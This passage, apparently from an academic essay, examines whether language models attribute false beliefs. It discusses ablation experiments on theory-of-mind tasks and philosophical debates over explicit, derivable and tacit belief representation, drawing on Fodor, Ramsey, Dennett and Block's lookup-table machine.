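| Llama-3-8B | 66 → 32 | 48 → 20 | 63 → 57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96 | 68 → 64 | 55 → 42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55 → 25 | 42.5 → 12.5 | 73 → 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 10.5 → 13 | 46 → 40 |

Llama-3-8B comes closest to what a shared rule predicts. Damage cut its scores on both kinds of false-belief story by more than half, while its control scores fell only slightly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant version, the damage improved answers about misleading labels and lowered control scores. Across all 14 models, false-belief scores fell by about 9 points on average and control scores by about 13.

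Those figures make it unlikely that the marked weights implement a rule used specifically for false beliefs. Scores on the controls could have dropped because the models defaulted to answering with the original location. But the damage also made models worse at copying passages word for word, especially long ones, a task that doesn't require representing anyone's beliefs. It also lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

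Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models encode word order. Most current transformers rotate the vectors used in attention by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention can reflect how far apart two tokens are. The marked weights were concentrated where this positional signal is strongest. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to the first token when there is nothing useful to retrieve, and changing the marked weights shifted some of that attention to other tokens. In Jamba, a model that doesn't encode position by rotation, the researchers found no group of weights whose alteration lowered the scores.

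In a news release from the Stevens Institute of Technology, the researcher Denghui Zhang says that the models form internal "beliefs" using patterns that track the positions of words and the relationships between them. A model needs word order to work out who saw what, but it also needs it for almost everything else, so the damage probably impaired a general ability that both a rule and a collection of shortcuts would depend on.

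The result is further limited because the researchers chose the weights using the same two kinds of story that they used in the test, and for each model they reported the number of weights that caused the largest drop. The intact models also seem to have learned little of the rule to begin with, since they were right only about 30 percent of the time on average when the character had watched the object move.

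### Beliefs, irony and outdated photographs

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, looked for a common cause across a wider range of tasks. They asked whether theory of mind relies on the same mechanisms as pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony. Across 48 models, scores on the two abilities correlated at 0.68. After controlling for model size and type, theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatics scores better than general language scores did.

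In 20 of these models, the researchers then searched for units, the individual numbers in a layer's output, that responded differently to stories about mental states and to control stories. One control story concerns an out-of-date printed bus timetable, which is wrong, as Anna is about the cup, but has no beliefs. The researchers set up to 1 percent of all units to zero, choosing those with the largest differences, and tested the models on other datasets. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units with the smallest differences. This experiment changes activations rather than weights, but it also tests whether several abilities depend on one component.

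Scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics fell slightly. For a model that started at 60 percent, the estimates imply a theory-of-mind score of about 54 percent after removing the selected units and about 55 percent after removing the comparison units. The gap for pragmatics was similar. Both gaps were statistically reliable, but most of the drop seems to have come from removing units, regardless of which ones.

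This design is stronger than Wu and colleagues' because the units were identified using stories that differed from the tests. The results still depended on which stories were used. Units found with stories about false beliefs or economic games did more damage than the comparison units. Units found with stories about irony and deceit generally did not, which is odd if irony and false belief share a component.

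The controls don't establish what the shared component is. General language scores showed no reliable fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish that pragmatics had suffered more. When Tsvilodub and colleagues tested some of the models on tracking objects and their changing locations, performance was damaged about as much as on theory of mind. A model that lost track of the objects in a story would make mistakes about beliefs whether it used a rule or a collection of cues, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

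Sahin's undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2026), compares beliefs with photographs more directly. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was given prompts in which either an agent's belief or a photograph no longer matched the world. In both cases, the answers depended on the same group of attention heads in the middle layers, which tracked the mismatch. Another group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model reused a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality, rather than memorising the stories or using machinery specific to minds.

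This supports a common cause, but the rule would be closer to "a record stays as it was until something changes it" than to "people believe what they have seen". The broader rule also covers photographs, but it is still a rule about beliefs, just as a calculator that adds distances can also add prices. But Anna, unlike a photograph, can look at the cup again and correct her belief. A model that treats beliefs and photographs differently in this respect needs something more than the mechanism Sahin describes, which could be another rule or a cue such as the word "photograph".

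## Can a belief be attributed without an explicit state that says so?

Suppose a network's weights dispose it to answer correctly about Anna however anyone words the question, but none of its states has the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue". Representationalists hold that such a network attributes no belief to her. We can set out their case as an argument:

1. A system attributes a belief to Anna only if it has a state with that attribution as its content, and the state helps cause the system's predictions about her because it has that content.
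2. A state can have effects because of its content only if it represents that content explicitly.
3. Tacit content is not explicit.
4. So a system in which "Anna thinks the cup is blue" is only tacit does not attribute that belief to her.

The words "because it has that content" make this stricter than representationalism as defined so far, but the argument fails without them. Yetman illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map to navigate relies on its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to soak up spilled milk does not. A state about Anna could likewise affect a network's answers without its content mattering, for instance by lowering the network's confidence in every answer.

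The conclusion doesn't cover a network that works out Anna's view from the story when asked. Such content is derivable, and it becomes explicit once the network derives it.

### Why Fodor thought only explicit content has effects

The second premise is Jerry Fodor's rule from *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Steiner quotes: "No intentional causation without explicit representation". Intentional causation occurs when a mental state has effects that depend on what the state is about. For example, if I want to catch a bus and believe that it leaves at nine, the time in my belief affects when I set out.

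It is puzzling how a physical state's effects could match its meaning, since a meaning can't physically act on anything. Fodor's answer relies on the form of symbols. *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Aydede's survey of the theory that people think in sentence-like symbols in the brain, quotes Fodor's comparison of a symbol's form with the shape of a key, which determines the locks it will open. If symbols with different meanings have different forms, and the system's operations respond to form, then a symbol's effects can match its meaning. This explanation requires a symbol, because content that nothing encodes has no form for the operations to respond to.

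Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, calls it a dogma that beliefs and desires have causal powers because of their meaning. If his suspicion is right, the first premise may require something that no state can provide, explicit or not. Yetman agrees that information has no causal power of its own, and requires only that the system's behaviour depend on the state in a way that suits its content. An explicit state could meet that standard, so the first premise is at least a reasonable requirement.

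### What Fodor exempts from his rule

Fodor restricts the rule to what he calls core cases, in which a thought occurs and plays a causal role. Most people believe that Paris has fewer than a billion inhabitants without ever having considered it. Aydede explains that Fodor's theory can treat such beliefs as inferences that a person could draw from what they explicitly represent.

Rules do not have to be explicitly represented either. Someone who knows that the shop is closed on Sundays, and that today is Sunday, concludes that the shop is closed, usually without representing the rule of logic that justifies the inference. Aydede compares this to the difference between a program and its data. Rules can be built into the machine, but the data must be explicit because the rules operate on them.

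Dennett's example of a chess program challenged this position. The program acted during games on its supposed belief in bringing its queen out early. As Aydede points out, Dennett didn't mean that it would come to believe this if somebody raised the matter. Fodor therefore couldn't dismiss the belief as merely potential and had to classify it as a rule.

Suppose we treat Anna's belief as data and the rule for attributing it as part of the program. Fodor's version of the argument then counts against a network in which her belief is tacit, but not against one in which only the rule is tacit.

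Steiner thinks that even this gives too small a role to content that isn't explicit. In a neural network, general knowledge stored in the weights influences which pattern of activity follows which, without becoming a pattern of activity itself. A model that has learned what "transparent" means might use that knowledge to infer that a character can see the popcorn in a bag, though no state encodes any general fact about transparent bags. Steiner concludes that content can play a causal role without being explicit. But he also doubts that intentional causation ever occurs without at least one explicit representation, so his objection does little to support attributing a belief about Anna to a network that has no explicit state about her.

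It is also debatable whether weights have their effects because of their content. Researchers can edit a model's weights so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, and its other answers about the tower then change to match. By Yetman's standard, that is some evidence that the content matters. A defender of Fodor could reply that the edit changed the mechanism, like rewiring an adding circuit to multiply, and that no part of the network reads the weights.

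The disagreement is about whether content needs a reader to have the right kind of effects. If it does, the second premise is nearly true by definition, since explicit content is content in a state that the system can read. If it doesn't, edited weights are a plausible counterexample. Fodor's comparison with a key can't settle this, because it shows how content could have effects through a reader, as a key does through a lock, but not that there is no other way.

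The third premise is true by Dennett's definitions, but not by everyone's. Steiner reports that on Clark's account, knowledge stored in the weights can be explicit if the system can easily use it in many ways. Clark's account would block the argument, but only because it classifies much of what Dennett calls tacit as explicit.

### Is tacit content a disposition under another name?

William Ramsey doubts that tacit content counts as content. He objects more generally that theorists call a state a representation without explaining how it serves as one. In *Representation in classical computational theories*, a chapter of his book *Representation Reconsidered*, he compares this to describing an American quarter without mentioning trade. We could know what the coin does inside a vending machine and how it came to be worth 25 cents, and still not understand how it serves as money.

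Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, another chapter of the same book, applies the complaint to the idea that a system's dispositions amount to knowledge that it represents "inexplicitly". He thinks this idea should be rejected, as he has already rejected the idea that a state represents whatever it reliably responds to. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, describes Ramsey's main counterexample to that earlier idea. A gun's firing pin moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, but nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, and it is enough to call it a relay. Ramsey would similarly redescribe most of the representations in neural network models as relays or dispositions, and he expects research would continue much as before.

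The firing pin is also a problem for Spitzer, who argues that a calculator's circuitry represents arithmetic because it carries information and has the function of doing so. Spitzer could reply that the pin's function is to strike the cartridge, not to carry information about the trigger. But the calculator's engineers wanted it to produce sums, and it isn't obvious that they also wanted its circuits to carry information about how to add.

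Suppose a network's weights dispose it to answer with whatever colour a character last saw. Saying that the weights tacitly represent the rule that people believe what they have seen may not explain anything more. The claim could mean that a single component produces all these answers, as Davies requires, but Ramsey could accept that and call the component a shared mechanism rather than a representation.

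Sprevak defends the idea that neural networks contain representations by appealing to their success. When a system reasons with an internal model of the world and gets things right, we can explain its success by saying that parts of the model stand for parts of the world. Sprevak sees no reason to limit this explanation to traditional computer programs. It works well for a pattern of activations that stands for Anna's view while the network predicts what she will do. It works less well for the weights, which operate on such patterns but don't stand for anything themselves. The rule built into the weights suits the way people form beliefs, which helps explain why the network's answers are right. But something can suit its circumstances without representing them, as an umbrella's shape suits the rain.

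Ramsey therefore has a good case that "tacit representation" is a misleading name. Whether a system without a representation can still attribute a belief depends on the first premise.

### Having a skill without the knowledge

Cummins reaches a similar view of rules by asking what makes something a belief. He thinks a representation can count as knowledge or belief only if it exists in the running system, is available as a premise in reasoning, and can be assessed against evidence. These conditions concern a system's own beliefs, but they apply directly to attributions, because an attribution is something the system itself takes to be true of Anna.

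"Anna thinks the cup is blue" is available as a premise only if the network can combine it with other information. Combined with "Anna is about to see that it is red", it should lead the network to predict that she will be surprised, and combined with "Anna wants a blue cup", that she will ask for this one. The attribution is open to evidence only if the network drops it when the story adds that Ben told Anna about the new paint.

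Models adjust their answers in this way. GPT-4o-mini usually did so when a character watched someone repaint the object. There is less evidence that models can reason from an attribution. In Steele and colleagues' sorting task, which didn't involve beliefs, reporting a colour and reasoning from it depended on different directions.

A rule built into the weights doesn't meet these conditions. If a prompt states that everyone in a story believes the opposite of what they see, a capable model might answer accordingly, but it would be following an exception in the prompt, and its weights would be the same for the next story. Training does change the weights in response to text, but it does so by reducing prediction errors, and the rule is never available to the network as a claim to check.

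Cummins concludes that a system can have a skill without knowing the things that people with that skill typically know. So a network could be good at predicting what people will do while having no beliefs about how people come to believe things. The built-in rules still matter, since Cummins holds that a system has representations only because of the instructions it executes.

### Could the right dispositions be enough?

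Dennett rejects the first premise. For him, a network attributes a belief to Anna if describing it that way reliably fits its predictions about her, whatever is inside the network.

Eric Schwitzgebel gives a more detailed dispositional account, in which to believe something is to match, closely enough, the set of dispositions that we associate with believing it. These include dispositions to act and speak in certain ways, to draw certain conclusions, and to have certain experiences, such as surprise on finding out otherwise. Someone who matches only part of the set is in between believing and not believing.

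This account, extended to attribution, fits the uneven performance of real models. The OLMo 2 model that correctly answered where David wrongly thought his wine was, but kept naming the wrong person as the one who had put it there, would partly attribute the belief to him. Representationalists can also allow degrees of attribution, but they have to find them in a state or its effects. The dispositions to have experiences are a separate problem, because it isn't clear that a language model has any. A dispositionalist could leave them out of the account of attribution, since the question is what belief the model attributes to Anna, not what it is like to be the model.

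Representationalists can object that dispositions don't explain why a system's responses fit together. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder despite changes in its surroundings. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all its routes, while a purely physical description would need a separate explanation for each. Similarly, if a network predicts that Anna will call the cup blue, ask for it when she wants something blue, and be surprised when she sees it, a single state would explain why the three predictions agree.

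This is a good reason to look for such a state, but a weaker reason to make it part of what "attributing a belief" means. Glass and dry spaghetti are both brittle, for different physical reasons. Physicists want to know those reasons, but we can call something brittle without knowing them. Likewise, a dispositionalist can treat the inner state as a promising explanation of how some systems attribute beliefs, while allowing that others may do it differently.

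Psychologists rarely talk as if dispositions settled what someone believes. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, cites the dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. He observes that such disputes often continue after the two sides have agreed on what the infant responds to and how it is disposed to behave. Dispositionalists have to say either that the two sides had not fully agreed on the infant's dispositions or that they had nothing left to disagree about.

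### Four criteria for a representation of belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether a state in a language model is like a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. They intended the criteria for the model's own beliefs, and we have to change all four to use them for beliefs the model attributes to somebody else.

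**Accuracy** requires what researchers decode from the state to be mostly true on questions the model should know the answer to. For an attribution, the decoded content must match what Anna thinks, which may be false. The test stories must therefore include false beliefs, because otherwise a probe that only detects the cup's actual colour would pass. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with probes that seemed to find what a model believed. The probes were more than 80 percent accurate on simple statements, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent when the researchers added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

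**Coherence** requires consistency across rewordings and logical combinations. If a model has a confidence of 0.9 that the cup is blue, it should have a confidence of 0.1 that it isn't. Attributions don't work like this, because Anna may have no opinion. If a is the model's confidence that she thinks the cup is blue, and b is its confidence that she thinks it isn't, then, provided that she doesn't contradict herself,

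a + b ≤ 1

The remainder, 1 − a − b, is the model's confidence that she has no view. A probe with only the options "she thinks so" and "she thinks not" would miss this third possibility, which was often the right answer in the stories about Bob and Carla.

Coherence also does not single out the model's own beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the property "believed by most Westerners" could pass the same consistency tests as truth. A probe meant to find what the model believes may therefore find what the model takes other people to believe.

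**Uniformity** requires that one decoding method work across topics. For attributions, the method should also work across believers, so that researchers can read Ben's view the same way they read Anna's. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its main purpose is to make the representation useful to researchers. A network could use a different code for each topic and still represent beliefs, so failing this requirement matters less to representationalists.

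**Use** requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief. In one of their examples, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to keep a person dry in the rain. If researchers alter the state that encodes "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treats that claim as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. To test an attribution, researchers would instead alter what the model takes Anna to think about umbrellas. The model should then predict that she will take the newspaper, but should itself still recommend the umbrella.

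The table applies the adapted criteria to the three kinds of content.

| Criterion | Explicit content | Derivable content | Tacit content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Researchers can decode it and compare it with what Anna thinks | Nothing to decode until the network derives it | Researchers can score only the answers |
| Coherence | One state can serve every wording | Separate derivations may disagree | Answers may agree, but there is no state to test |
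| Uniformity | One code may serve many people and topics | The procedure may be uniform, but the result has no code yet | No code to compare |
| Use | Editing the state should change predictions about Anna | The same, once derived | Editing weights changes how the network answers, not a record of Anna's view |

Tacit content does badly in the table, but that doesn't independently support the first premise. The criteria are for states that researchers can decode, so content without such a state was bound to fail them. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. Decision theorists, for example, infer what people believe from the bets they accept.

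They look inside models for practical reasons. They argue that a model can't collect winnings from a bet and that its behaviour is limited, but that researchers can inspect and change every number in it. The games that Sohail and colleagues played with GPT-5 suggest that the point about behaviour is weaker than it was in 2024, because a long series of choices against an opponent reveals much more than a single answer about a cup.

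### A machine that stores every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers have written down every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints its next line. It would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it obviously had no intelligence of its own.

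Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, mentions this machine, usually called Blockhead, alongside a horse called Clever Hans. Hans tapped out the answers to sums by reading unintended cues from his handler. Dispositionalists have no trouble with Hans, because he would have failed with his handler out of sight. Blockhead is harder for them because, until the conversation reaches the limit, it answers every question about Anna correctly, including why she is surprised.

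Blockhead is also a problem for representationalists, because its memory is full of explicit sentences. One entry contains the story of the cup, a question about Anna and the reply "Anna thinks the cup is blue". That sentence is physically stored, and it causes the answer when a mechanism reads it. If an engineer changed *blue* to *red* in that sentence, the answer would change too. An explicit state with the right content is therefore not sufficient for attributing a belief, even when editing the state changes the answer as expected.

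Fodor had already accepted a similar view, that a representation counts as a person's belief only if it plays the right role for that person. Aydede gives the example of a computer that multiplies two numbers by manipulating ones and zeros, which are explicit but don't correspond to anything we would call a thought about the multiplication. Blockhead's sentences don't meet Fodor's condition because their only role is to be printed.

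If the engineer changed *blue* to *red* in one entry and then asked whether Anna would be surprised to see a red cup, Blockhead would still answer that she would, because that reply is in a different entry. Experiments on language models that change a colour and then ask only for the colour could not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

Dispositionalists can reply that nobody could build Blockhead. If a person can choose among a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, the machine needs 1,000ᵏ entries for turn k. By the twenty-seventh turn, that is 10⁸¹ entries, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real system that converses as well must reuse its parts. Broad competence is therefore good evidence that a system isn't a lookup table, even if that competence isn't what makes a belief attribution correct.

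Grzankowski argues that we can treat a child's success on a false-belief test as a sign of understanding because we know that children's brains resemble those of adults who understand. We don't have this knowledge about language models, which have different hardware and have read far more text than any child, so he recommends looking inside them instead of relying on their test results.

### A network that keeps nothing

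A network could work out Anna's view whenever a question requires it and then discard the result. Between questions, none of its states would have the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue".

This shouldn't trouble most representationalists, since Fodor's rule requires an explicit state only when a thought is having effects. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. They note that a standard transformer keeps no memory between conversations, and that requirements on how beliefs should change over time are more controversial than those on beliefs at a single moment. People, too, often work out what a friend would think about something only when it comes up.

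Whether the network satisfies the representationalist depends on what happens during the derivation. One version of the network first forms a state with the content "Anna thinks the cup is blue" and then uses it to predict what she will say. Another goes directly from the events of the story to each prediction, with separate routes for what she will say, which cup she will pick and whether she will be surprised. Only the first version satisfies the representationalist, although both give the right answers and neither keeps a record of her belief.

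Errors could help distinguish a network that derives the belief once and keeps it from one that derives it again for each question. Suppose a derivation goes wrong 5 percent of the time, and researchers ask ten questions about the same belief in each story. A network that derives the belief once will get all ten right in 95 percent of stories and all ten wrong in the rest. A network that derives it again for each question, with independent errors, will get all ten right in only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of stories. Both will answer 95 percent of the questions correctly overall. Derivations from the same text would tend to fail together, so the actual difference would be smaller.

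A network that stores nothing between questions has a practical disadvantage by the coherence criterion, because it may attribute one belief to Anna in one answer and a different belief in the next. Its attributions would then be unreliable, but each could still be genuine while it lasted.

### The rule, the attribution and the mark

Representationalists can accept a tacit attribution rule more easily than other tacit states. Fodor doesn't require rules to be explicitly represented, and the regress argument shows that every system must apply some rules without consulting them. A network that turns "Carol saw Anna paint the cup blue" into an explicit state about Carol's belief can attribute that belief to her even if the rule "people believe what they have seen" is only built into its processing. This holds whether the rule is a disposition, as Ramsey would say, or a tacit representation,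 as Spitzer would.

Some psychologists and philosophers might still require more than this for theory of mind. If theory of mind is literally a theory, a body of knowledge about how minds work, then a system that has it should know the rule it uses to attribute beliefs. By Cummins's standard, executing a rule doesn't amount to knowing it, so a network that merely executes the rule would attribute beliefs without having a theory of them.

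The attribution itself has to be explicit, at least while the network is using it. All representationalists agree on this, but they disagree about what form the state must take. Aydede separates two claims that Fodor combines. The first is that thinking something requires a mental representation with that meaning. The second is that such representations are built from parts according to a grammar. If the second claim is true, a state representing that Anna thinks the cup is blue needs separate parts for Anna, thinking, the cup and blue, and a system that can represent "Anna thinks Ben is late" should also be able to represent "Ben thinks Anna is late". Someone who accepts only the first claim can allow the state to be a single vector without that grammar.

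Experiments have so far found separate pieces: labels that link characters to objects, a value slot that carries the colour, and a router that selects whose colour to report. Steiner allows one representation to be spread over several parts of a system, so he could count these pieces as a single vehicle if together they had the function of carrying the attribution. A stricter representationalist would require one structure that later layers use as a claim about Anna. No experiment has yet found such a structure inside a network, though a model can write the attribution out as a sentence and then process that sentence as input.

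Representationalists disagree most about whether the mark that makes a state a belief must be explicit. In Fodor's theory, the symbols need not differ between believing that the cup is blue and wanting it to be blue. The same mental sentence counts as a belief or a desire depending on how the system uses it, as if the system kept beliefs in one box and desires in another. A network could similarly keep Anna's views in a separate box without having a symbol for "thinks".

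When I attribute to Anna the belief that the cup is blue, however, her believing it is part of what I think, whereas my own belief that the cup is blue is only about the cup. In Aydede's formulation of the theory, a person needs a representation that means P to think that P, and here P is "Anna thinks the cup is blue". Taken strictly, the theory therefore requires the mark to be part of the explicit content. A network with a separate box for Anna would then predict her correctly without representing that she believes anything, much like Dienes and Perner's pretending child.

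A more lenient representationalist could reply that meaning depends on use. If the network uses whatever is in the box to predict what Anna will say, what will surprise her and what would change her mind, then a colour in that box means that she believes the cup has that colour, and the network needs no further symbol. This is close to the dispositionalist's position, but it still requires an explicit state with the colour as part of its content.

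The router might settle the question for particular models if it does more than select a colour. Ward (2026) takes up Ramsey's challenge for directive states, which guide a system's behaviour instead of describing how things are. Ward argues that such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about an outcome through different kinds of behaviour. So far, researchers have only seen the router change which colour a model names. If the same state also made the model predict Anna's choices and her surprise from her point of view, it would pass Ward's test and be harder to dismiss as a relay. Even then, it might represent only an instruction to answer from Anna's point of view, and a strict representationalist would want evidence that it also represents Anna as believing that the cup is blue.
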